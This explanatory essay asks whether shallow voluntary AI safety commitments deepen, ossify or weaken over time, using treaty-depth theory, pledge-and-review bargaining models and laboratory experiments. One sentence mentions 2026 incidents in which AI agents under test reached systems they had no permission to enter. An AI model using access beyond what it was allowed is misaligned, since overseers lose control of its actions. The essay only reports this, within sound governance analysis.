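# Whether shallow voluntary AI commitments deepen over time or ossify

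## What it means for a pledge to deepen, ossify or weaken

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their models, secure them or disclose facts about them, though no law requires it. Governments have brokered the best-known sets. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven American companies. More pledges followed at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and on 29 September 2026 six technology executives signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's new term for AI. Most of the signatories are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

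In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the first White House commitments, the Biden administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three years later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the new White House accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. People who study such pledges disagree about whether making modest commitments leads to stronger ones.

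Optimists see voluntary commitments as a step towards law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford described how this happens. One company adopts an internal policy, governments and companies turn such policies into joint commitments, the workable parts become best practice, and legislators write that practice into law, perhaps with additions. He argued that aviation followed roughly this path, with airlines adopting safety practices through industry associations and federal rules later building on them. Courts may give such practices legal force before legislators do, since a judge in a negligence case will often look at what a company's competitors do.

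Pessimists expect the pledges to stall or shrink. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the economic reason, which is that safety costs money and rivals can spend less on it, so competition pushes companies to let their commitments weaken. Wildeford granted much of this, pointing to Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025. Another worry is that a pledge will displace the law it was supposed to prepare for. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it unclear whether the 2023 commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

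### Depth, compliance and breadth

To choose between these views, we need a measure of how much a pledge requires. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, developed one for treaties. Ideally, they would call an agreement deep if it captured most of the joint benefit of perfect cooperation in its field. Because that benefit is very hard to estimate, they instead measured depth by how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Applied to companies, depth is how much more a commitment makes a company do than it would have done otherwise. They added that the depth a treaty requires can differ from the depth it achieves.

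A party complies when it does what it promised, so it can comply by promising very little. Some scholars had found that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have done harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a better-funded one, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she hasn't considered that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

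States also tend to choose treaties that require little change. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which fit both sides' existing plans. More generally, Raustiala (2010) argues in *Information and International Agreements* that governments unsure how burdensome a promise will be often negotiate treaties that keep the status quo, which are then rarely violated.

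Scorecards of AI companies require the same caution. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments of 2023. Early signatories tended to score high, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. These scores measure compliance but don't show whether the pledge changed what the companies did, because the companies that already did the most may have been the first to sign.

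Breadth is how many of the relevant parties have joined. The 2023 commitments broadened quickly, with eight more companies joining that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adding signatories does not by itself make any of them do more. Breadth can also fall from one pledge to the next. Microsoft signed in 2023, but its chief executive attended the 2026 ceremony without signing. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, on the world trade regime, distinguishes the design of an agreement, when depth and breadth need not conflict, from its later life, when each new member may make cooperation harder to deepen. Formal models of this problem examine sequencing, the order in which cooperation gains members and depth.

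### A baseline that moves

Suppose a firm pledges to spend 10 units on safety testing when it would have spent 8 anyway. The depth of the pledge is the difference, 2. Two years later, testing has become normal practice, and the firm would spend 10 even without the pledge. The firm still complies in full and the wording has not changed, but the pledge's depth has fallen to 0.

To catch this, an observer has to estimate the baseline. Downs and colleagues offered two estimates and admitted that both were crude: the state of affairs when the parties signed, or a projection of the trend before that. Suppose the firm's spending was 6, 7 and 8 units in the three years up to signing. The signing-day baseline stays at 8, so the pledge's measured depth stays at 2. The trend baseline rises to 9 a year later and to 10 the year after, when the pledge no longer requires anything extra. In an industry whose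 practice improves from year to year, the signing-day estimate therefore overstates the depth of old pledges. Either estimate can fail when the party itself changes. The START treaty cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union, whose plans supplied half of the baseline, soon ceased to exist.

The subtraction also assumes that practice would have risen without the pledge. If rivals tested more because this firm had promised to, and the firm then kept pace with them, the true counterfactual may still be 8. If so, the pledge had a larger effect than the subtraction shows. This is roughly the stepping-stone view, so a general rise in testing can't settle the argument without a comparison, for instance with similar firms in places the pledge didn't reach.

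Baselines can fall, too. If competitors cut their testing and the firm, left to itself, would now drop to 5, the unchanged pledge of 10 has a depth of 5 and is much harder to keep. Downs and colleagues showed why with a model of two countries that would each set a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so larger cuts need longer retaliation to hold. Two periods of punishment for cheating are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even endless punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and only the direction applies to AI. A pledge with no penalty beyond bad press can probably hold at a shallow level, and a firm whose pledge has become harder to keep has a reason to break or rewrite it.

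Subtracting the baseline from the pledge doesn't account for rapid progress in AI. If adequate testing took 20 units for today's models and 40 for the next generation, a pledge of 10 would fall from half of what is needed to a quarter, even if the baseline stayed at 8 and depth at 2. Here the ideal measure that Downs and colleagues found too hard to use is closer to what matters for safety. Wildeford's worry about speed concerns the same problem. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, whereas AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years.

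Finally, real pledges seldom come with a number like 10. The 2026 accord commits its signatories to work with an independent auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Until each company decides what an audit involves, there is little to compare with a baseline.

### Where a shallow pledge can go

A commitment deepens when its depth increases over successive versions or rounds. It ossifies when it stays in force at its first, shallow level. It is diluted when a revision weakens or removes something promised earlier. A pledge may also only gain members, become law (codification), or take the place of a law that would otherwise have passed (replacement). Each of these outcomes can be confused with something that resembles it.

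| Path | What would show it | What could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Deepening | Later versions demand more, and signatories do more than they otherwise would | A stricter text that only catches up with normal practice |
| Breadth without depth | New signatories join and carry on as before | A long list of names on which some late joiners did change their practice |
| Ossification | Renewals repeat the first terms, and signatories still do little extra | An unchanged text that binds harder because the baseline has fallen |
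| Dilution | A promise disappears, loses its trigger or turns from "will" into "may" | A promise that has moved to a companion document |
| Codification | A statute imposes the content of the pledge, with penalties | A statute that only obliges companies to publish a policy of their own |
| Replacement | Legislators drop, delay or narrow a bill because the pledge exists | A bill that would have failed anyway |

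A ratchet is a rule or process that lets commitments become stronger but not weaker. It guards against dilution, but a pledge under a ratchet can still ossify.

Some agreements do deepen. The best examples that Downs and colleagues found were world trade and European integration, and in both cases enforcement grew along with depth. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, either side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions once in its history. Under its successor, the World Trade Organization, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Downs and colleagues also allowed that cooperation can deepen with little enforcement when changes in technology, prices or ideas reduce what a party gains by defecting. Such changes can also increase that gain, and they thought that cheaper nuclear weapons were already weakening the nonproliferation regime.

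To tell the paths apart, one has to examine text, conduct and law separately. Text is the easiest to observe. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. He sorted every commitment into one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. He counted a change if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength of obligation, disclosure requirements or consequence. One of his rules tilts the results towards weakening, because he classed a commitment as weakened if the same revision strengthened it in some respects and weakened it in others.

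Even a careful reading of a pledge cannot establish how a company behaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found looser wording in some revised frameworks, but cautions that a company might tighten its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. Conditional promises are even harder to assess. A developer that has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready, but has never reached that point, behaves as it would without the promise. Deleting the promise weakens the text immediately but changes the developer's behaviour only if that situation arises.

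A pledge can become legally binding without becoming deeper. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, after any material modification, to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, but developers still have a good deal of freedom to decide how much testing the framework promises. The 2026 accord has so far changed only the text of pledges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though it raises the possibility of codification later.

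### Pledge and review

The best-known procedure for raising shallow pledges is the pledge and review system of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Each party sets its own pledge, the parties review the pledges together, and new ones follow at fixed intervals. Milkoreit's *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* recounts that negotiators forcefully rejected the idea at Copenhagen in 2009. In *Paris*, Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) explained why it later drew in almost every country. Governments could write what they liked, so the plans ranged from ambitious to near business as usual, and staying out would have been more embarrassing than joining. Depth therefore has to come from later rounds, which they argued requires that everyone expect regular upgrades and be able to see whether others keep their word. They also thought a stable outcome was possible in which governments carry on as before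 and the agreement protects their reputations. Frontier AI developers have adopted about half of the procedure. They write their own frameworks and revise them alone, while the signatories of the 2026 accord have agreed to meet regularly on common standards, which falls short of reviewing one another's pledges.

### What each kind of evidence can observe

Laboratory experiments handle the baseline best, because an experimenter can run the same game with and without pledges and compare the results, but the players risk only small sums for an hour or so. In a formal model, the baseline is an assumption. Researchers can use the model to work out when a small first step makes a larger one worth taking, but not whether AI companies meet its conditions. Climate treaties offer real pledges by governments over several rounds. Outsiders can measure the emissions, but they can only estimate what emissions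 would have been without the treaty. Older industry codes, such as those in chemicals and forestry, have existed long enough to show whether they grew stricter and whether law followed, whereas AI pledges have existed for barely three years.

Most of the evidence on AI commitments comes from documents. Government-brokered pledges and successive versions of company frameworks show what companies promised and whether revisions strengthened or weakened those promises. Outside ratings add what companies disclose about their practice, but a score can also change because the raters changed their criteria. The AI agent incidents of 2026, in which models under test reached systems they had no permission to enter, provide rarer evidence of what companies did after a safeguard had failed and when caution meant giving something up. Statutes show which promises have become legal duties, but not how much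 any company changed because of the law.

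## Formal models of starting small, starting broad and building up

A group that wants an agreement can invite nearly everyone at the start and accept modest terms, or begin with a few keen members and admit the rest later. Economists and political scientists have compared these strategies in formal models, mostly of trade and pollution treaties. Their conclusions differ largely because they assume different things about who must consent to a change and whether all members must meet the same standard.

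### Admitting the keenest states first

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) make the best-known case for starting small. They noticed that many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have, and argued that founders can have a rational motive for this.

In their model, states vote on a single level of cooperation that binds every member, such as a limit on pollution. Each state has an ideal point, the level it would choose if it could decide alone, and it likes a proposal less the further it is from that point. Changing the level takes a two-thirds majority. The core is the set of levels that no two-thirds majority would vote to replace. Because two-thirds is a high bar, the core covers a range of levels, and where a treaty ends up within that range depends on where it began.

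Their example has 31 states, which we can number from the keenest on cooperation to the most reluctant. If all of them join at once, the treaty starts near the ideal point of state 16, in the middle. Changing it takes 21 votes, but only fifteen states want deeper cooperation and only fifteen want shallower, so it stays the same. If every state gradually comes to want more cooperation, the treaty still doesn't deepen until state 21 wants it to, because the twenty keener states are one vote short. From then on, the treaty follows state 21's ideal point, although it began near state 16's.

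A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of starting small. State 31 initially wants 1 unit of cooperation, state 30 wants 2, and so on up to state 1, which wants 31. The level each state wants then rises by one unit a year. The inclusive treaty begins at 16 units, stays there for five years, and reaches 21 in year 10.

Suppose instead that the eleven keenest states begin alone. They might settle on 26 units, the ideal of state 6, their median member. Going further takes eight votes, which they soon have because all of them are keen, and by year 10 their treaty stands at 34. The other twenty states then join one at a time. Many of them find 34 too demanding and vote to lower it, but they can't pull the treaty below about 31. At that level only states 12 to 31 want less, and their twenty votes are one short of two-thirds. The same 31 states, with the same preferences, now have a treaty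 of 31 units instead of 21, because the two-thirds rule that held back the inclusive treaty also protects the depth the founders reached before the others joined.

This lead is temporary if preferences keep rising. In the example, the treaty would stay at 31 until year 20, when state 21 also wants that much. After that, it would be no deeper than the inclusive treaty. Twenty states also had no obligations for the first ten years.

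Downs and colleagues tested their prediction on trade within the European Union from 1958 to 1992 and on twenty environmental agreements. Neither test can easily separate the effect of admission order from the effect of the founders' enthusiasm. States choose whom to invite, and very keen founders may want both a small group and demanding terms. Small agreements would then be deeper even if admission order had no effect.

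Later evidence is mixed. According to *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, the few studies that compared agreements with one another found little sign that larger ones are shallower. The paper instead follows the world trade system over time and estimates how much more two countries traded when both were members. GATT and the World Trade Organization each raised trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect shrank until it was no longer statistically significant as more countries joined.

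That result supports the general worry about breadth but fits poorly with the advice to start small. GATT began with a couple of dozen mostly like-minded governments, and its effect on trade still faded. The paper attributes this to deciding by consensus, which gave every newcomer a veto. In the 31-state example, consensus would let state 31 set the pace, and the inclusive treaty would not deepen for fifteen years. GATT's members also got around their existing commitments by replacing forbidden tariffs with barriers that the rules didn't cover. The big exception was the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization, which the United States and the European Community used their economic power to conclude.

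### One standard for everyone, or one for each member

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objected that the trade-off follows from assuming that all members must adopt an identical policy. He illustrated the older argument with eleven states, numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven vote by simple majority, they choose state 6's ideal point. If only states 1 to 5 form a club, they choose state 3's, which is much stricter. Oddly, Gilligan pointed out, states 1 and 2 could then raise their pollution to state 3's level and still comply.

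His figure also helps show why a strict standard may have little depth. Suppose that without a treaty state 1 would emit 1 unit, state 2 would emit 2, and so on up to state 11, and that states already below the limit stay where they are. The five-member club has a limit of 3 units, so only states 4 and 5 have to cut emissions, by a total of 3 units. The eleven-member treaty has a laxer limit of 6, but states 7 to 11 have to cut a total of 15 units. Someone who compared only the texts would think the club's treaty was deeper.

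Once each member can have its own level, the reason for keeping reluctant states out disappears. In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a list of members with a separate limit for each, and if any invited state refuses, bargaining restarts with a new proposal. A reluctant state can join on easy terms without lowering what the keen states do. Because states are trading cuts for cuts, its joining may even lead them to do more. Gilligan deliberately chose the harder case for cooperation, where outsiders benefit from the cuts as much as members do.

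He thought this explained why the founders of several postwar institutions never debated breadth versus depth. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 percent of the world's market economies, and GATT admitted India early on, though it was among the world's most protectionist countries. He accepted that the older argument may hold where members do share one policy, as with the European single currency.

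Gilligan's objection is convincing about the founding of an agreement, but it doesn't establish whether separate commitments will rise afterwards. A party that sets its own level can also promise exactly what it was going to do anyway, which is the usual complaint about pledge and review.

### What parties offer when they write their own pledges

In *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (2022), the economist Bård Harstad models why a party that proposes only its own contribution would offer more than suits it. His answer is that the party fears the others will reject the deal. In his game, all parties announce their pledges at the same time, and the pledges take effect only if every party accepts the whole set. A rejection delays the agreement, which the parties want to avoid. If everyone knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate, the parties could end up offering no more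 than they would have without an agreement. When they are unsure, a somewhat larger pledge reduces the risk of delay, so each party gives some weight to what the others want.

Harstad calls that weight w. At w = 0 a party ignores the others' gains, and at w = 1 it counts them as fully as its own. Under conditions he considers reasonable, pledge and review gives a w between 0 and ½. w rises when the parties are more uncertain about each other's patience. It falls when their circumstances change together, because the others are then most willing to reject a party's offer when delay hurts that party least.

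Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, built w into a model of climate policy. Let x be what a party pledges beyond business as usual, so x is the depth of its pledge. Each unit is worth α to every other party. The pledge costs the party βx²/2, which means that each further unit costs more than the one before. The party chooses x to maximise its own payoff plus w times the payoffs of the other n − 1 members. One more unit adds w(n − 1)α to this sum and costs βx. The party stops where the two are equal, which gives

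x = w(n − 1)α/β

Setting α and β to 1 allows a comparison between broad agreements with a low w and narrow ones whose members take full account of one another.

| Members (n) | Weight on others (w) | Pledge per member | Total of all pledges | Net gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 261 | 214.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In the top two rows, broader membership leads to deeper commitments. The thirty parties care much less about one another than the five do, but each pledges more than twice as much because its effort benefits 29 others instead of four.

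But those two rows assume a fixed membership, and in Harstad's model parties can stay out and still benefit from what the members do. He found that an agreement can then hold at most 1 + 2/w members, rounded down to a whole number. That is seven when w is 0.3 and three when w is 1, as in the lower rows. An eighth party would get 7 × 1.8 = 12.6 units of benefit by staying out. If it joined, all eight would pledge 2.1 each, so it would get 14.7 from the others, less about 2.2 for its own pledge. That leaves 12.5, so it would do better to stay out. To keep thirty members, w would have to fall to about 0.07, or the parties would need another motive for joining, such as the embarrassment of being left out.

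Even with free entry, the seven members of the shallow agreement do about twice as much in total as the three members of the deep one. This advantage depends on the shallow agreement attracting more parties. If every party that matters would join a deep agreement anyway, lowering w only makes the pledges smaller. Likewise, if many parties are committed to joining whatever the terms, a deep agreement already has a large membership and a shallow one adds little.

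Harstad illustrated this with the two main climate treaties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound 37 countries to emission cuts, and 195 have made pledges under the Paris Agreement. He took w to be 1 for Kyoto and about 1/97 for Paris, and calculated that the committed countries would prefer the Paris method only if there were no more than 28 of them. He also found that the committed countries would switch to the broad, shallow method sooner than is best for the world as a whole, because they gain when outsiders start to contribute but ignore the loss to outsiders who used to benefit from a deep agreement for free.

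These results depend on simple assumptions, such as a cost that rises with the square of the pledge and parties that are mostly alike. *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) tests a simplified version of the bargaining game in an experiment.

### Short agreements and repeated rounds

Parties in these comparisons decide once whether to join. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2022) lets membership change over time and assumes, as Harstad did, that signatories cooperate only partially. In this model, a coalition can start small and grow large. Broad, shallow agreements end sooner than narrow, deep ones but leave the parties better off. If the model is right, a pledge that lapses after a few years may still have been worth more than a demanding agreement among a few parties that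 lasts for decades.

Shallow pledges are also easier to enforce, as the tariff model of Downs and colleagues showed. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) derived a simple condition for this by modeling an agreement that collapses for good if anyone breaks it. Parties keep their pledges as long as w is no more than 2δ, where δ measures how much they value the future relative to the present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Full cooperation (w = 1) needs a δ of at least 0.5, while a pledge with w = 0.3 needs only 0.15.

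Under Harstad's condition, the largest pledge the parties can sustain also depends on how likely they are to notice a breach. When δ is 0.5, they can sustain the fully cooperative pledge if the others are certain to notice a breach, but only a third of that if the others notice a breach one time in five. Better monitoring could therefore make a deeper pledge possible even if nobody's preferences changed.

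It is less clear that regular rounds of new pledges deepen commitments. In Harstad's climate model, the parties can negotiate every five years, and each time they pledge the same amount beyond business as usual. Total effort still rises, because countries with pledges invest more in clean technology and carry it into the next round. But the business-as-usual baseline rises too, so the pledge has ossified by the definition of depth used here.

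Frequent rounds can even discourage preparation. A country that has invested heavily in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so others will expect more from it in the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest less as the negotiation approaches. In the last period before a new round, they invest no more than they would without an agreement. Harstad's ideal interval balances this problem against the benefit of updating pledges as technology improves. AI developers may face a similar incentive. A company that shows it can run thorough safety tests at low cost makes it easier for others to ask for a stricter promise.

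In Harstad's formula, x can rise from one round to the next only if something on the right-hand side changes. More parties could join, the parties could come to care more about one another's interests, or cooperation could become more valuable (a higher α) or less burdensome (a lower β). Theorists who favour shallow starts argue that early steps can cause such changes.

### When a first step changes the next one

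Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, argued in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) that the standard picture of climate politics, in which everyone waits for everyone else to cut emissions, leaves out important features of the problem. Cutting emissions often benefits the party that does it, for instance through cleaner air. Parties also differ a lot in how willing they are to act, and action by some can make action cheaper or more attractive for others. Under these conditions, an agreement can be useful by helping the willing to start, even if it binds nobody else at first.

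A small example shows how this mechanism can succeed or fail. Ten firms would each benefit privately from serious safety testing, which is worth 10 to the keenest firm, 9 to the next, and so on down to 1. Testing initially costs 9.5, so only the keenest firm does it. Suppose its work lowers the cost for the others by 1, perhaps because it publishes its tools and trains people who later work elsewhere. The second firm can then test for 8.5, so it joins. Each new firm lowers the cost by another 1, and eventually all ten are testing. But if each firm lowers the cost by only 0.4, the second firm would face a cost of 9.1 for a benefit of 9, and the process stops after one firm. An observer who saw only the first firm start testing couldn't tell which case it was.

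Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, applied similar reasoning to governments. Drawing on examples from Germany and California, they asked which earlier policies might remove the obstacles that keep a climate policy weak. German subsidies for renewable power, for instance, helped bring down the price of solar panels and gave firms and households a stake in keeping the policy. A stricter policy that would have failed at the beginning may then have enough support to pass.

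This claim is more specific than the hope that parties will become more ambitious with practice. Someone has to identify the obstacle and choose a first step that reduces it. That step can be small, but it has to require something new. A pledge to do what a company already does gives it no reason to hire testers or build new tools, so the next step is no easier than before. On this view, an early AI pledge should be judged by whether it left behind something that makes a stricter pledge easier, such as a pool of independent auditors or a shared set of tests.

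Early steps can also make later ones harder. A company that has built its procedures around a weak standard may resist a stricter one, and officials who can point to an existing pledge may feel less pressure to go further. Costs may also rise. If each generation of models is harder to test than the last, β increases even as the tools improve, and pledges could become shallower while companies get better at keeping them.

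### Whether the assumptions fit AI developers

The 1998 argument for starting small assumes that preferences move steadily towards more cooperation. Downs and colleagues had reasons to expect this in trade and the environment, including the spread of liberal trade theory and better information about environmental damage. They thought their model suited security least, which seems right, since rivals who feel safe enough to cooperate one year may feel threatened the next.

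AI has something in common with both kinds of problem. Evidence about the risks may build up, as evidence about pollution did. But governments see a lead in AI as a military and economic advantage, and companies see it as a commercial one, so a rival's progress can make either less willing to hold back. Google weakened its commitments in 2025 when it dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance. One case doesn't establish a trend, but it is reason enough not to assume that cooperation will steadily increase.

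Voluntary AI pledges also lack the rule that makes starting small work. In the 31-state example, newcomers can't weaken the treaty without a two-thirds majority, so it stays as deep as the founders made it. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework without anyone else's approval. Even if the keenest developers agreed on strict terms, no voting rule would keep those terms in place if their preferences later changed. Following the 1998 approach in 2023 would also have required the first seven signatories of the White House commitments to agree on terms that the eight later signatories were not yet ready for.

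Gilligan's objection applies to some AI pledges better than to others. The White House commitments of 2023 were the same for every signatory, which gives reluctant companies a reason to bargain for a weaker common text. Company frameworks can differ, so one developer's lax framework doesn't by itself require a stricter developer to weaken its own. But if a developer reserves the right to weaken a safeguard because of what its rivals do, the least careful rival can influence everyone's level of safeguards even without a common standard.

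Harstad's model adds up the parties' contributions, so extra effort by one party makes up for neglect by another. This is reasonable for greenhouse gases, because a tonne cut by one country offsets a tonne emitted by another. It is doubtful for severe AI accidents or misuse, because thorough testing at five companies may do little about a dangerous model released by a sixth. The more safety depends on the weakest developer, the less it helps to admit reluctant companies on easy terms, as Gilligan recommends, and the less a small club of careful companies can achieve alone.

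Harstad's explanation of why parties offer anything extra also fits AI badly. In pledge and review, a country offers more because it worries that others will reject the deal. No AI developer needs its rivals' approval for its safety framework, so by this logic w should be close to zero unless a government or customers can refuse what the company offers. The leading AI companies also know one another well and face many of the same market pressures, and in Harstad's theory both conditions go with smaller pledges.

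Finally, there are few frontier developers, so a shallow pledge can gain only so much by attracting more of them. Suppose that six companies matter, with α and β again equal to 1. If w is 0.4, all six join and each pledges 2 units, for a total of 12. If negotiators soften the terms until w is 0.1, no more companies can join, and the total falls to 3. Three companies in a deep agreement would do twice as much. Yet each of the six would be slightly better off than a member of that deep agreement, with a net gain of about 2.4 instead of 2, because the soft pledge takes so little effort to meet. Companies could therefore sincerely prefer the pledge that everyone signs, even though it achieves less.

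One solution is to give members a benefit that outsiders can't have. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, argued that benefits like better access to trade may be valuable mainly because they let the group bargain for more ambitious cuts with less risk of losing members, rather than because more countries join. Access to government contracts might play the same role for AI companies, if those that weakened their commitments lost that access.

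## Laboratory experiments on pledging and review

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement hoped that countries would promise more, and do more, if others would judge them. Economists have tested this by paying students to play games with similar rules.

### Reviewing promises

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 German students play a game in groups of five. Each player had twenty poker chips, five worth 10 cents and fifteen worth €1. Every chip a player contributed to the group's pool paid 5 cents to each member. Contributions could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would cost every player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, so a group could eliminate it only by contributing all 100.

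Cooperation in this game benefits the group, but each player has an incentive to leave it to others. Above the threshold, contributing a €1 chip brings the group €2.25 in expected benefits, but only €0.45 goes to the player who contributed it.

Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an amount and contributed in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see what everyone else had done. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's pay. After three practice rounds, the groups played once for money.

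Without grading, players proposed a target of about 79 chips on average. They proposed about 13 more when they knew grading would follow the pledges or come at the end. Pledges also rose, but contributions changed much less. The largest increase in contributions, 19 percent, came with grading at the end and could have been due to chance (p = 0.112). With that increase, the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent, which corresponds to contributions of roughly 58 and 69 chips.

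Most of the loss occurred between pledging and contributing. Raising the target by 13 chips added 2.6 per player, and the regressions suggest that players raised their pledges by about that much. But each extra chip pledged was associated with only 0.3 more chips contributed. Players' expectations of one another mattered more, with each extra chip they expected from the others associated with nearly 0.8 more of their own. A few free riders could therefore greatly reduce a group's contributions. The six groups that ended at or below the threshold averaged 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, and the other members then cut back too.

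All four treatments included pledges, so this experiment measured the effect of review but not of pledging. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested both, along with fines. Its 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three for up to 18 rounds. Each player chose how much to produce. Producing more earned a player more but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their income for the round. A purely self-interested player would produce 25.8 units, while 19.2 each would be best for the group.

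After three ordinary rounds, some groups began to make pledges, which they renewed every three rounds. A majority had to approve the pledges, and each player then decided whether to join. In some of these groups, members paid a fine for every unit above their pledge. Half of the treatments also had peer evaluation, in which players awarded one another reputation points and the winner had a tree planted in their name. Del Ponte and colleagues reported these averages for the later rounds:

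| Treatment | Units produced | Joined | Pledged less than they used to produce | Kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

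None of the treatments significantly changed production. Fines made players more likely to keep their pledges, raising compliance from 90 to 98 percent when there was no peer evaluation. Peer evaluation may have made pledges less ambitious, since the share of players promising less than their earlier production fell from 33 to 16 percent, but this difference isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players gave fewer points to those who produced a lot, but losing points didn't lead anyone to produce less.

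The average pledge was between 25 and 26 units, more than players produced, so most pledges had no depth even though players kept nearly all of them. This is the orchestra problem that Downs and colleagues described.

### Pledges that the other side can refuse

Lippert and Tremewan got better results from a game in which pledges took effect only if both players accepted them. Students in Auckland played in pairs for twenty rounds, with a new random partner each round. Each had 12 units and could put some or all of them into a shared project, which paid each player three quarters of a unit for every unit invested. If both invested everything, each ended up with 18. If one invested everything and the other nothing, the investor ended up with 9 and the partner with 21.

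In the ordinary version of the game, the generous player gets 9 units. With pledge and review, she sees that her partner has pledged nothing, votes no and keeps her 12 units. Her partner also gets 12, instead of 21. Average contributions were 5.5 units with pledge and review, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game, and they didn't decline over the twenty rounds as they usually do in such experiments.

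Lippert and Tremewan think this works because many people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if others do. In ordinary games, they give less and less as they meet selfish partners. When they can refuse a bad deal, they can test each new partner without risk, so one bad experience is no reason to pledge less to the next person. Selfish players also had a reason to be generous, because partners tended to reject a pledge of nothing. That made it the least profitable choice, and the most profitable pledge earned about 25 percent more.

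Harstad's theory predicted almost no cooperation in this version, because players knew exactly how much they would lose from a rejection. It predicted full contributions in another version, where players learned only after pledging whether a rejection would leave them with 6 units or 18. Contributions there averaged just 3.3. Some players who would have received 18 units by rejecting accepted worse deals, apparently out of kindness, which weakened the incentive to pledge a lot. In a third version, players learned these amounts before pledging, and contributions averaged 3.5.

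Even so, players earned about 10 percent more in all three versions than in the ordinary game. In the two versions where fallback amounts varied, pairs usually rejected the project when both players had 18 to fall back on and carried it out when it was worth more to them.

### One commitment for everyone

Players in these experiments each chose their own pledge. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, compared this with negotiating a common commitment. They ran six one-day conferences with student clubs in Germany and Switzerland that simulate United Nations meetings. At each conference, they randomly divided twenty delegates between two committees representing the same ten parties, including the United States, China and the European Union. One committee agreed on a non-binding common goal, and each country then set its own emission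 cut. The other negotiated a uniform carbon price for the countries that voted for it. The instructions described both the national cuts and the carbon price as binding under international law.

On average, the price committees agreed to cut emissions by about 20 percent over 2030 to 2050, and the others by about 5 percent. With so few conferences (six), the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. Committees that relied on individual commitments set common goals that were about as ambitious, but their national cuts fell well short of those goals. The price committees' advantage came from their promises for 2040 and 2050, which no delegate would have to carry out.

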